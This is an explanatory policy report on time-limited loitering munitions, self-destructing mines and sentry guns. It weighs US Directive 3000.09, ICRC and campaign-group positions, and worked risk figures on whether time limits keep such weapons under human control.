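# Time-limited pursuit and deterrent munitions: can weapons that attack on their own for a set time remain under human control?

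## What these weapons are and what the dispute is about

Time-limited pursuit and deterrent munitions are weapons that, once a person has launched or laid them, can find, follow or wait for a target and strike it without further human input. They can do this until their timer, battery or fuel runs out. Simple versions have existed for decades as mines that destroy themselves after some hours or days. Many newer ones are drones that search for a target. Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether the time limit keeps such weapons under human control.

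The M86 pursuit deterrent munition, a small American antipersonnel mine, is the only weapon with an official name close to the term in this report's title. When special forces withdraw from an area, they place it by hand to delay the enemy soldiers chasing them, according to the National Research Council's *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001), which calls it the "pursuit denial munition". The Federation of American Scientists dates its fielding to early 1991 and lists ambushes, hit-and-run raids and urban fighting among its uses.

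The mine arms itself about a minute after a soldier activates it. From then on, anyone who disturbs it or one of its triplines sets it off. If nobody does, it blows itself up after a set time. The US Army manual *TM 9-1345-203-12* gives the factory setting as 4 hours plus 0 to 20 per cent (at most 4 hours 48 minutes) and orders soldiers not to go back into the area.

The M86 deters pursuit by lying still and, despite its name, does not pursue anyone. It cannot distinguish a pursuing soldier from a farmer who takes the same path. The National Research Council listed the inability to distinguish combatants from noncombatants among the disadvantages of the American mines of the time. The soldier who lays the M86 decides where the danger is and when it begins, but the time it ends has already been fixed at the factory. The engagement window is the period between those two moments, when the weapon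 can strike without further human input. By design, the soldier is somewhere else for most of that period.

### Weapons that move and weapons that wait

The weapons in dispute fall into two families. The first consists of munitions that move to find or follow a target, and it includes loitering munitions, drones with terminal lock, and interceptors. Loitering munitions are flying weapons that can wait over an area before diving on a target and destroying themselves. With terminal lock, a person picks an object on a screen and the drone follows it on its own for the last part of the flight. This helps when jamming, terrain or distance cuts the radio connection between operator and drone, a problem known as link loss. Interceptors chase incoming missiles or drones.

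A "time-limited pursuit munition" is a munition that, once released, can search for or follow a target and strike it without further human input, but only for a set time. The term is a convenient description, not a legal or military category. Armies classify these weapons under categories such as missiles, drones or loitering munitions. The official definitions are based on the role a person plays and have no separate class for weapons with a time limit.

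The other family, deterrent munitions, consists of munitions and fixed weapons that are placed to discourage approach and wait until something triggers their sensors. Examples include the M86 and the larger self-destructing mines that the National Research Council describes, which have self-destruct times from 4 hours to 15 days depending on the model. Automatic sentry weapons, fixed guns that fire when a sensor registers an approach, work on the same principle, but they need not expire on their own and may stay active until someone switches them off. The Phalanx, an automatic ship-defence weapon, is similar, and Defense One (2021) cited it as one of the few autonomous weapons already in service.

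The families overlap somewhat. The Hornet, an American anti-tank mine, waits for its target and then pursues it, though only for a short distance. It lies on the ground for up to 30 days, detecting vehicles by sound. When an armoured vehicle comes within 100 metres, the mine launches a smaller munition that flies over the vehicle and fires down at it. As with every other weapon discussed here, there is a gap between the last human action and the strike.

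### When a person picks the target

Much of the argument about that gap uses the word "autonomous", and people mean different things by it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition. The most detailed official wording is in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets US policy on developing and using such weapons.

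The department defines an autonomous weapon system as any weapon that, after a person has activated it, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 definition used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch pointed out in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) that the department dropped "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

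A weapon system is semi-autonomous, by contrast, if the department intends it to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The group has to be a particular one, such as a certain formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of ships. A model of tank does not qualify, however narrowly it is specified.

Two loitering munitions illustrate the distinction. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, made by the American company AeroVironment, could keep pursuing a selected target if the data link failed, but a person flew the weapon for most of its flight and gave up control only for the final dive. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, detects radar transmitters and attacks them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) treats the Harpy as arguably an autonomous weapon under the American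 definition, and the Switchblade as a weapon that operators largely piloted. Both can finish an attack alone, but the Switchblade's operator chooses a particular object before giving up control, whereas whoever launches a Harpy chooses a type of signal and an area to search, and may never learn which transmitter it hits.

That is why when a person picks the target is a better guide than the word "autonomous". A weapon can do much of its own steering and still count as semi-autonomous. The Department of Defense puts "fire and forget" missiles in this class, including some that find their target only after launch, as long as crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are ones an operator selected. The classification therefore depends partly on how crews use the missile, and on the target still being roughly where they expected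 it.

That expectation becomes harder to meet as time passes. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The formation was a specific target group at launch, but it is much less clear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. The American definitions do not settle this.

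### Target profiles, and the odd position of mines

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes respect for the laws of war, a person activates an autonomous weapon, and sensor data that match a generalised "target profile" then trigger the strike. This profile is the sensor pattern that the weapon treats as a target, such as a radar signal, a shape or a heat signature. In the ICRC's view, the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

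The British group Article 36 argued in *Target profiles* (2020) that the target profile should be the basis of any legal definition, because these weapons vary widely in physical form but all match sensor data to a profile. The concept is useful for weapons with a time limit because it directs attention to what could match the profile while the weapon is active, which may include things the user never considered.

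The two approaches treat mines differently. The Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive, so the one weapon officially named "pursuit deterrent" falls outside the main American policy on autonomy. The ICRC, in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, writes that mines "can be considered rudimentary autonomous weapons", because the vehicle or victim, not the user, sets off the strike. Even a sophisticated missile that steers itself to its target can be semi-autonomous if someone picked that target before the strike, while a simple tripline mine counts as a rudimentary autonomous weapon because nobody picked its target.

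### In the loop, on the loop, and meaningful human control

A second set of terms describes the person's role during the attack. A person "in the loop" must approve each strike. A person "on the loop" watches and can stop the weapon, but it will strike if they do nothing. When people are "out of the loop", the weapon needs no one after activation.

These phrases correspond only roughly to the American classes. The Congressional Research Service equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, a class that includes fire-and-forget missiles. A person selects the target of such a missile in advance, but nobody has to authorize its final approach. The difference between the two is considerable for a weapon with a long engagement window, because the strike may come hours after a person chose the target at launch.

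The operator's position can also change while the hardware stays the same. The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that an operator must decide whether to attack once the drone has found a potential target, which puts the operator in the loop. The drone could in principle attack without this approval, and a change of policy might be enough to remove the requirement.

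American policy has moved somewhat in this direction. A June 2026 Bloomberg report, in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes revised targeting doctrine that envisages a shift from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The definitions are also under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, but the 2023 wording appears to be the latest public text.

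Critics of these weapons usually invoke "meaningful human control", the standard that people must know enough about a use of force, and have enough influence over it, to be accountable for it. How much is enough is contested. An operator can have one without the other, for example by knowing the target but being unable to call off the strike, or by having a stop button but a poor picture of the scene.

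The United States uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. American officials have deliberately left "appropriate" flexible so that the level of judgment can vary with the weapon and the setting. People who ask for human control may therefore mean control over the strike itself, while those who ask for human judgment may accept a human decision to launch. Neither phrase specifies a time limit.

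### The law in the background

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to all these weapons, and three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions require an attacker to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking what the target is, choosing a less harmful weapon, or calling off an attack when it becomes clear that the facts have changed.

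All three depend on facts about a particular place at a particular time, and an engagement window separates the person's decision from those facts. The ICRC asks how a user can know, when activating the weapon, whether the shape that triggers the strike will be a military vehicle or a civilian car. Even a military vehicle may have civilians standing next to it at that moment. This worry is usually slight for a missile that flies for twenty seconds, but it is serious for a mine that stays live for fifteen days. Most of the weapons in dispute fall between these two cases.

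States are negotiating whether the existing rules are enough, mainly under the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties decide by consensus. Anews reported in November 2026 that the convention's review conference had given its expert group on autonomous weapons a new mandate for 2027 and 2028, and had left open whether the instrument the group is drafting will be legally binding.

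### The question and three answers

The question is whether a weapon that attacks on its own, but only for a set time, remains under human control.

One answer is that such a weapon does remain under human control, because the person who decides to launch or lay it, knowing what it will attack, where and for how long, has already exercised the control that matters. American policy, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, comes closest to this view.

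Opponents answer that no time limit can replace a person's approval of the strike itself. They build on *Targeting people* (2023), a briefing from Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups. It states that when sensor data match the target profile, an algorithm rather than a human decides to use force.

The remaining answer is that the law must set several limits, including on how long a weapon may attack, what it may target and where. This fits the approach of the ICRC (2026), whose lawyers want a treaty that prohibits unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulates the rest.

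## How a time limit bounds a weapon, and what it leaves open

A soldier who lays an M86 cannot change its four-hour limit, which is set at the factory. A drone crew may be able to choose how long its munition searches and to call it off by radio. Both weapons are time-limited, but their users have very different amounts of control over the limit, and the weapons do different things when it expires.

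### Four kinds of clock

The simplest limit is endurance, the time until the fuel or battery runs out. The designer sets most of it. The user can shorten it before launch, sometimes just by adding weight, but nobody can lengthen it afterwards. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021), a survey for Stop Killer Robots, describes the Drone 40, a small Australian quadcopter that soldiers fire from a grenade launcher. It flies for 30 to 60 minutes, but for only about 12 with a payload of 110 grams. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a 2017 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives a far wider range across loitering munitions, from 10 minutes for the American Switchblade to 9 hours for the Harpy NG, a successor to the Harpy. Better batteries increase these times, so a limit based on endurance alone loosens over the years without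 anyone deciding that a longer engagement window is acceptable.

Most loitering munitions cannot return to base, and SIPRI reports that they destroy themselves if they find no target. Some of the larger ones can return, but they have to keep fuel for the trip, so they can attack for less time than they can fly. The Drone 40's operator can also disarm it remotely and land it.

The user sets a programmed mission timer to suit the task. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study for SIPRI and the ICRC, describes fail-safes that users adjust before launch. If the weapon goes beyond its set time or area, it stops, destroys itself or returns to a particular place. Users can change the setting in flight only if the design allows it and the link is working. They can also limit how long a weapon operates by deactivating it remotely, but this is a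 weaker limit because it fails if the link is down when the time expires.

A timer can apparently also set when the window opens. Operators of the Norwegian Naval Strike Missile, for example, set a minimum time of flight. The campaign group Article 36 sensibly treats the time of use and its duration as separate things to control, since half an hour on a market road carries a different risk before dawn than at noon.

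A third sort of clock starts when the weapon loses contact with its operator. The designer or user sets its length in advance, and the operator cannot change it until contact returns. The length can be zero. Trophy, an Israeli system that shoots down missiles aimed at vehicles, apparently shuts down if it is on an uncrewed vehicle and loses contact with the remote operator. Early versions of the Switchblade 600 could carry on after losing contact. A designer could also have the weapon abort after a set number of seconds. Outsiders often cannot tell which of these a munition does because, as Kayser notes, companies' promotional material does not always make the extent of automation clear.

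Self-destructing mines commonly have two time limits. A timer blows up the mine at a set time. If that fails, the battery eventually runs down and the mine can no longer fire, which is called self-deactivation. Depending on the model, the factory or the soldier sets the timer, and usually no one can change it remotely once the mine is on the ground. The battery has to outlast the timer, so a mine that fails to destroy itself may stay live for some time after the set time, and it still contains explosive after the battery is flat.

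A munition can still do harm when its time runs out. The Mini Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, carries an 8 kg warhead. If a munition of that size destroys itself, it does so wherever it happens to be. If it crashes without exploding, someone has to deal with the warhead. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC wants the law to require that a weapon can be deactivated, with self-destruction or self-neutralization "where necessary".

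### The limits that go with the clock

A munition flying at 100 km/h for 30 minutes could end up 50 km from where it started, so a time limit is of little use for a moving weapon unless someone also restricts where it may strike. Before launching the Dual-Mode Brimstone, a British missile that can search for its own targets, the operator assigns an area and has to assess whether friendly forces or civilians might be inside it. American policy now includes both limits. Scharre (2023), a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, notes that the original directive mentioned only time and that the 2023 text added geography.

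The target profile restricts what the weapon may strike. Brimstone attacks only armoured vehicles, and can reportedly use its radar image to reject buses, cars and buildings. Some profiles change during the flight. Munitions in the Harpy family can carry a prioritised list of targets, and move on to secondary targets if they don't find the preferred ones. The user has to accept a strike on anything on the list, because the weapon turns to the later entries as the search goes on, when the user's knowledge of the area is most out of date.

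The effect of a time limit also depends on how many times the weapon can strike. In thirty minutes of autonomy, a loitering munition can attack only once, whereas an automatic gun can keep firing unless it runs out of ammunition or somebody turns it off. Users may also be able to enter a no-strike list of schools, hospitals or places where civilians are likely to be, but because people move, the list protects them less well than it protects buildings.

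SIPRI reports that a person supervising a loitering munition can abort an attack until a few seconds before impact. They can then send the weapon back to circling, order it to destroy itself or, with some models, bring it home. In practice, the operator has to act earlier, because it takes time to notice a problem and for the weapon to respond to a command. Boulanin and colleagues put the weapon's response delay at anything from milliseconds to minutes.

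These limits can partly substitute for one another. Boulanin and colleagues argue that a weapon that operates for a long time needs a narrower target profile, a tighter area and stronger fail-safes than one that operates briefly. They tried different combinations of limits at a workshop, using fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and concluded that probably no single combination fits every situation. According to a working paper published by the United Nations (2019), restrictions on task, time, area and environment might reduce a weapon's unpredictability "to some extent", but some will always remain because it comes from the weapon's interaction with its surroundings.

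### When the link or navigation fails

Several of these limits work only while signals get through. An operator needs a communications link to abort an attack. An area limit depends on accurate position data, and if jamming corrupts the weapon's satellite navigation, the weapon may leave the permitted area while its software still places it inside. An onboard timer keeps running even when the weapon is jammed, which is probably the best argument for having one.

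Since an enemy can try to cut the link, Boulanin and colleagues advise planners to assume that supervision may become impossible and to rely more on the target profile and fail-safes. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, gives more detail on what the software should do. He uses the term "permission state" for the set of actions the weapon may take without fresh human input. When the evidence behind one permission fails, the weapon should lose that permission at once but keep the others. For example, a munition with unreliable navigation might no longer be allowed to attack, but could still observe, track an object, relay data or fly to a designated area. It might still be allowed to attack certain kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree.

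One objection is that an enemy who knows this will jam continuously and be safe. Oktenli replies that the enemy is jamming anyway, and that leaving a weapon with full authority when its evidence is poor does not defeat the jamming. This reply is convincing for a munition searching an area, where bad evidence directly raises the chance of hitting the wrong thing. It is less convincing for a munition whose operator had already picked an object before the link failed. Terminal lock exists to finish that kind of attack, and it would serve no purpose if the weapon gave up whenever the link dropped.

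### Whether permission should return by itself

Lost signals often return. Suppose a loitering munition loses its link and its navigation becomes unreliable, so the software withdraws permission to attack. A few seconds later, a clean position update arrives or the link briefly returns. If the software restores full permission as soon as one reading crosses a threshold, the munition may repeatedly gain and lose permission to attack. An enemy could exploit this with short bursts of interference, which can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate.

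Oktenli proposes making a weapon's permissions quick to lose and slow to regain. Heating controls work in a similar way, switching on at one temperature and off at another so that they don't switch rapidly around a single setting. One good reading after thirty seconds of bad ones should not be enough to restore a permission. The evidence should stay good for a while, an independent source should confirm it, an operator should approve, or some combination of these. He also wants each restored permission to lapse if the facts behind it change, for instance if the munition starts tracking a different object, and testers to try to trick the weapon into restoring a permission too early. His article is an opinion piece and reports no tests, but the problem it describes would arise in any weapon that can lose and regain permission to attack.

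He does not insist on involving a person in every case, and would allow a different rule for a short-range defence under heavy attack than for a munition searching near civilians. Much seems to depend on whether the link or only navigation has recovered. If the link is back, asking the operator usually takes only seconds, so there is little reason to skip that step unless a missile is about to hit. If navigation has recovered but the link is still down, there is nobody to ask, and the position fix can show that the munition is inside its area but not who else has entered in the meantime. For a weapon searching where civilians may be present, the safer rule is to withhold permission to attack unless an operator approves before the time limit expires. Some weapons will then expire without striking a legitimate target.

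An intermittent link can also keep the time limit from ever expiring. For example, a munition might be allowed to continue for 60 seconds after losing its link, with any contact resetting the count. If the link returns for one second in every 50, the 60 seconds never run out. Designers can avoid this by counting total time without contact, or by adding an overall limit that no signal can reset.

### Three moments of selection

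What the clock measures depends on what a person had chosen when it started.

When an operator picks a particular object and the munition follows it for a few seconds, the time limit sets how long that choice has to stay valid. The tracker may switch to a different object by mistake, or someone may walk up to the target, but the munition does not search for new targets. The ICRC excludes this kind of "locking on" from its definition of an autonomous weapon.

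When a person picks a class of target and an area, and the weapon searches for minutes or hours, the length of the search limits how much ground it can cover and how many things it can encounter. Brimstone, in its self-targeting mode, and the Harpy both work this way. In 2017 SIPRI could identify only four loitering munitions in service that could find, track and attack targets entirely on their own, all of them Israeli. Most of the others were remotely controlled. That count is now old, and Kayser found four years later that weapons had been operating autonomously for longer and over larger areas.

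When a weapon waits for a target to come to it, a time limit reduces how many people are likely to encounter it. For example, if an average of one person a day walks a path with a tripline across it, at random times, the chance that someone sets off the mine within 4 hours is about 15 per cent. With a 15-day timer, someone almost certainly will. The shorter timer makes an encounter less likely but does not make the mine more accurate.

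The Super aEgis II, a South Korean automatic sentry gun, can detect a person 3 km away in daylight, but it relies on heat and movement, which do not distinguish a civilian from a soldier. The manufacturer, DODAAM, originally designed it to carry out every step of an engagement alone. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added modes in which a person supervises the gun or has to enter a password and give the order to fire. According to DODAAM, all its customers at the time of SIPRI's study used the mode that requires a person to give the order. They wanted human approval even though the gun stays in one place and the area it covers is much easier to know in advance than the area a drone searches.

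### What 30 seconds and 30 minutes expose

The numbers below illustrate the difference between a short search and a long one. They do not describe any real weapon.

A munition flies at 100 km/h and its sensor covers a strip of ground 200 metres wide. In 30 seconds it searches about 0.17 square kilometres, and in 30 minutes 10 square kilometres. Suppose there are 5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre and the software wrongly matches 1 per cent of them to its target profile. The expected number of false matches is

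speed × strip width × time × vehicles per square kilometre × false-match rate.

The expected number of false matches is about 0.008 over 30 seconds and 0.5 over 30 minutes. The chance of at least one false match in 30 minutes is therefore about 39 per cent (1 − e^−0.5).

The speed is realistic, if anything a little low. Kayser gives the Mini Harpy's loitering speed as 55 to 85 knots (roughly 100 to 157 km/h). At the top speed, 30 minutes of searching would cover nearly 16 square kilometres, and the chance of at least one false match would rise to about 54 per cent.

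Time is only one of the terms being multiplied, though, and changing the others can have just as large an effect:

| Time searching | Civilian vehicles per sq km | False-match rate | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5 | 1% | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 30 minutes | 5 | 1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 30 seconds | 300 | 1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 30 minutes | 0.083 (one per 12 sq km) | 1% | 0.008 | 0.8% |
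| 30 minutes | 5 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 30 minutes | 5 | 5% | 2.5 | 92% |

A time limit restricts exposure only indirectly. Exposure means the number of things the weapon could mistake for a target and how likely it is to mistake each one. Thirty seconds over a crowded town carries the same risk as half an hour over farmland, and half an hour over near-empty desert carries no more risk than 30 seconds over farmland. A rule that allowed every munition the same number of minutes would therefore permit very different risks.

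A shorter time limit also does not, by itself, make the weapon more discriminating. The example can be extended to include one real target per 10 square kilometres, software that recognises nine out of ten of them, and a munition that dives on the first match it finds. After 30 minutes, there is about a 27 per cent chance that it has struck a civilian vehicle, a 48 per cent chance that it has struck a real target and a 25 per cent chance that it has expired without striking anything. After 30 seconds, the chance that it has struck a civilian vehicle is 0.8 per cent, and the chance that it has struck a real target is 1.5 per cent. The ratio is five wrong strikes to nine right ones in both cases, because the shorter limit reduces all strikes in the same proportion. Improving the ratio takes a better target profile or an area with fewer civilians. The ratio gets worse if the real targets leave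 during the search.

This assumes that the munition flies over fresh ground, that vehicles are spread evenly and that errors are independent. Real searches break these assumptions in ways that can raise or lower the risk. A munition circling over one square kilometre repeatedly passes over the same five vehicles. If it misidentifies a tractor because of its shape, further passes add little risk, but if the error depends on light or viewing angle, each pass adds another chance of error.

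Errors may also come in clusters. In an extreme case, the software might work perfectly on 99 days out of 100 and mistake every vehicle for a target on the remaining day, perhaps because of bad weather or enemy deception. The average error rate is still 1 per cent, but the chance that a 30-minute search produces a false match falls from 39 per cent to about 1 per cent. This lowers the risk of launching a single munition, but if fifty are launched at once on the bad day, all fifty may fail together.

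False matches increase with time, and the user's knowledge of who is nearby goes out of date even if the weapon identifies its target correctly. A person walking in a straight line at 1.4 metres per second covers 42 metres in 30 seconds and 2.5 km in 30 minutes. So after half an hour, anyone who was within 2.5 km of the target at launch, an area of about 20 square kilometres, could be standing next to it. Doubling the engagement window doubles the area the munition searches but quadruples the area from which a bystander could have arrived.

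## The view that the decision to launch is the human control

People who treat the launch as the moment of control think the weapon carries out a decision the commander has already made, so nobody has to watch it. A commander who launches a munition for half an hour cannot know who will be standing near the target when the time is up. Supporters of this view can accept that, and reply that it is a reason to choose the length of time and the area with care.

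### The argument from parameters of use

The argument starts from weapons that almost nobody calls uncontrolled. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell but decides where it lands. A submarine crew that fires a homing torpedo gives up a little more control, because the torpedo steers itself and may detect its target only after travelling some distance. The crew still chose the ship, the direction and the moment to fire, and the torpedo runs out of fuel if it misses. If these weapons are under human control, then control cannot require people to keep directing a weapon after they fire it.

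On this view, human control requires a person to set the limits within which the weapon acts, and tighter limits leave less to be determined by the weapon. Suppose a commander restricts a munition to attacking radar transmitters for 20 minutes in a valley that contains no civilian radar. The munition selects which transmitter to hit, but the commander has already accepted an attack on any transmitter within those limits.

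According to this argument, the expiry time limits how long the commander's assessment of the valley has to remain accurate. It also prevents a single launch decision from authorizing attacks indefinitely. A commander who wants to continue after 20 minutes must launch again, presumably with fresher information.

Supervision during the flight may also add less than it seems to. A person watching a video feed sees only a small part of the scene and may know less about it than a planner who studied the area for days. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war in Iran, and outdated data had reportedly listed the school as a military facility. Someone asked to approve such a strike at the last second would be no help if they relied on the same data. But the example is also a problem for relying on the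 launch decision, since a decision based on that data would have been just as bad.

A launch decision therefore amounts to control only if the commander understands how the weapon behaves and the facts behind the decision stay true until the weapon expires. Both conditions are usually easy to meet for a torpedo fired at a warship in open sea. For a munition that searches farmland for half an hour, it is doubtful that the facts will stay true. The view is therefore strongest for weapons with short engagement windows and narrow target profiles that are used in empty areas, and relying on it requires some way to keep weapons within those limits.

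### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States does this through a policy directive. Ash Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version in November 2012, and the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) replaced it on 25 January 2023. Its central requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains what this involves in practice, and its description nearly matches the launch view: a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously".

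The time limit appears in a clause about testing that covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Testing, training and doctrine must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

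A munition might carry enough fuel for two hours when its crew wants it to search a road for only 20 minutes, while the road is closed to traffic. Fuel can't serve as the limit in this case, so the munition needs a timer or some other way to stop. If it has found nothing after 20 minutes and the link works, the operator can decide whether to continue the search. If the link is down, the operator can't make that decision, so the munition has to stop.

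This clause is a real constraint, and a better one than endurance alone, because it ties the weapon's time limit to a human purpose. But it specifies no length of time, so a commander who intends a munition to hunt until its fuel runs out complies with it. The directive's glossary also does not define "engagement", so it is not entirely clear whether the limit covers the whole search or only the attack on a target that the weapon has found. The first reading fits the reference to area better.

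The directive excludes mines, so the clause applies to pursuit munitions that search for a target but not to self-destructing mines, which can stay active for much longer.

Most of the directive's other safeguards also apply before launch. Military departments must certify that operators have trained in the weapon's capabilities. Lawyers must review the weapon. Its controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the weapon will, and must include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. People who authorize or operate the weapon must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

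Autonomous weapons usually also need two senior reviews. Before formal development, two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, must approve the weapon and verify that its design meets the timeframe requirement. A slightly different group of three must approve it again before troops receive it.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised defences that protect bases, ships and vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. The exemption for defences does not cover attacks on people, so an automatic sentry gun that could fire at an approaching person without an operator's approval would need the review.

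The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The general policy would still apply, so a weapon fielded under a waiver would have to keep to its intended time and area, but the senior officials would not have to check that it did.

### Neither a ban nor a person in the loop

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each strike, though news reports have often described it in these ways. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and prohibited no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). He presented it as a set of requirements for weapons the department might want to build. The Congressional Research Service also states that American policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal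 autonomous weapons.

Before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the Defense Department's policy. The 2023 directive does not use the phrase in its requirements or definitions either. Instead, it defines a class of weapons that can attack without further operator input and explains how to get one approved.

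Pentagon officials still use the phrase "in the loop". In June 2026 a department official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The phrase ordinarily means that someone approves each strike, which the directive does not require. The official's claim is defensible only if "in the loop" means that a person decided to use the weapon in the first place. The official may have meant that, since the same statement placed responsibility on the operator and the chain of command.

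Someone who hears that a person is always in the loop will probably picture an operator looking at a target and pressing a button. Under the directive, the operator may have launched the weapon an hour earlier and never seen what it hit. The launch view can be defended, but describing it in the language of strike-by-strike approval overstates how much control the policy provides.

Even so, according to Just Security, the directive is most naturally read to mean that the American military does not currently authorize deploying any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. It adds that no report indicates otherwise, although the department has not directly confirmed this. If no such weapon is in use, the directive's permissive part remains largely unused for the munitions discussed here, and there is little experience to show how well it would work.

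### Whether "appropriate" sets any minimum

The main objection is that a standard of "appropriate" judgment excludes almost nothing. A commander could send a munition to search a whole district for any armoured vehicle until its fuel ran out, and still maintain that the level of judgment was appropriate. The timeframe clause does not help much, because it only requires the weapon to match the commander's intention, which may itself be careless.

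In a 2018 white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government defended its flexible wording by arguing that no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" should apply to every context. This is a sound point. Requiring a person to approve every shot could make a defence against a volley of missiles useless, but the same requirement might barely hinder a munition searching near a village. A fixed time limit would have a similar defect.

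The right time limit varies, but a rule can still set a minimum standard that every limit must meet. Suppose a commander launches only after confirming that no civilian is in the area, and must set the timer so that the area is still at least 95 per cent likely to be clear of civilians when it expires. If the chance of a civilian entering in any minute is p, and each minute is independent, the chance that nobody has entered after t minutes is (1 − p)^t. The figures below are invented to show how the rule would work.

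| Chance that a civilian enters, per minute | Area still clear after 5 minutes | Area still clear after 30 minutes | Longest timer that meets the 95% standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 55% | 2.5 minutes |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 97% | 51 minutes |
| 0.01% | 99.95% | 99.7% | 8.5 hours |

The same standard produces timers from a couple of minutes to most of a working day. These times are less precise than they look, because the commander would have to estimate p, often from poor information, and real traffic comes in bursts. Still, a commander who set a 30-minute timer in the first of these places would violate the standard, whatever he or she intended. Directive 3000.09 contains no such standard. The white paper's argument justifies flexible time limits, but not omitting the standard they are supposed to meet.

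A second reply is that the meaning of "appropriate" is settled case by case, as testers, lawyers and senior officials decide whether each weapon's design and intended use leave enough room for judgment. This is a sensible way to apply a general standard, and courts do much the same with words like "reasonable". But courts publish their decisions, while the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Outsiders therefore cannot see what it has treated as appropriate.

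The senior review may not have been used by the time of the 2023 revision. Breaking Defense inferred from a Pentagon statement that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or any that did had received a waiver, though it noted that later statements were more ambiguous. Only the second possibility would be a concern, because it would mean that the main safeguard had been waived every time it applied.

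Newer evidence about related procedures comes from a survey published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. It surveyed 10 officials, each working on a different Pentagon project that uses AI. The projects included weapons and tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that four of the officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled three of its 10 authorized posts.

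These tenets are separate from the timeframe clause, and they come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. Most of the projects had at least begun to follow them, and some were at an early stage. Ten officials out of more than 300 projects is also a small sample. But Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's responsible AI strategy. The procedural reply therefore depends partly on people in such projects knowing and applying the guidance, and the survey gives some reason to doubt that they reliably do.

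Defenders also appeal to responsibility. *Human Responsibility Retained*, published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, says the American standard rests on the rule that people must retain full responsibility for lethal decisions. A commander who will answer for whatever the weapon does has a strong reason to choose its limits well.

This works only as far as someone can hold the commander responsible. Just Security gives the example of drones sent after a tank formation that has since scattered, and finds it unclear whether, or how, the commander who approved the original target would bear responsibility for unlawful strikes on single tanks. Even when commanders are held responsible for a munition, that gives them an incentive to control it but not the means, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite he could not have prevented.

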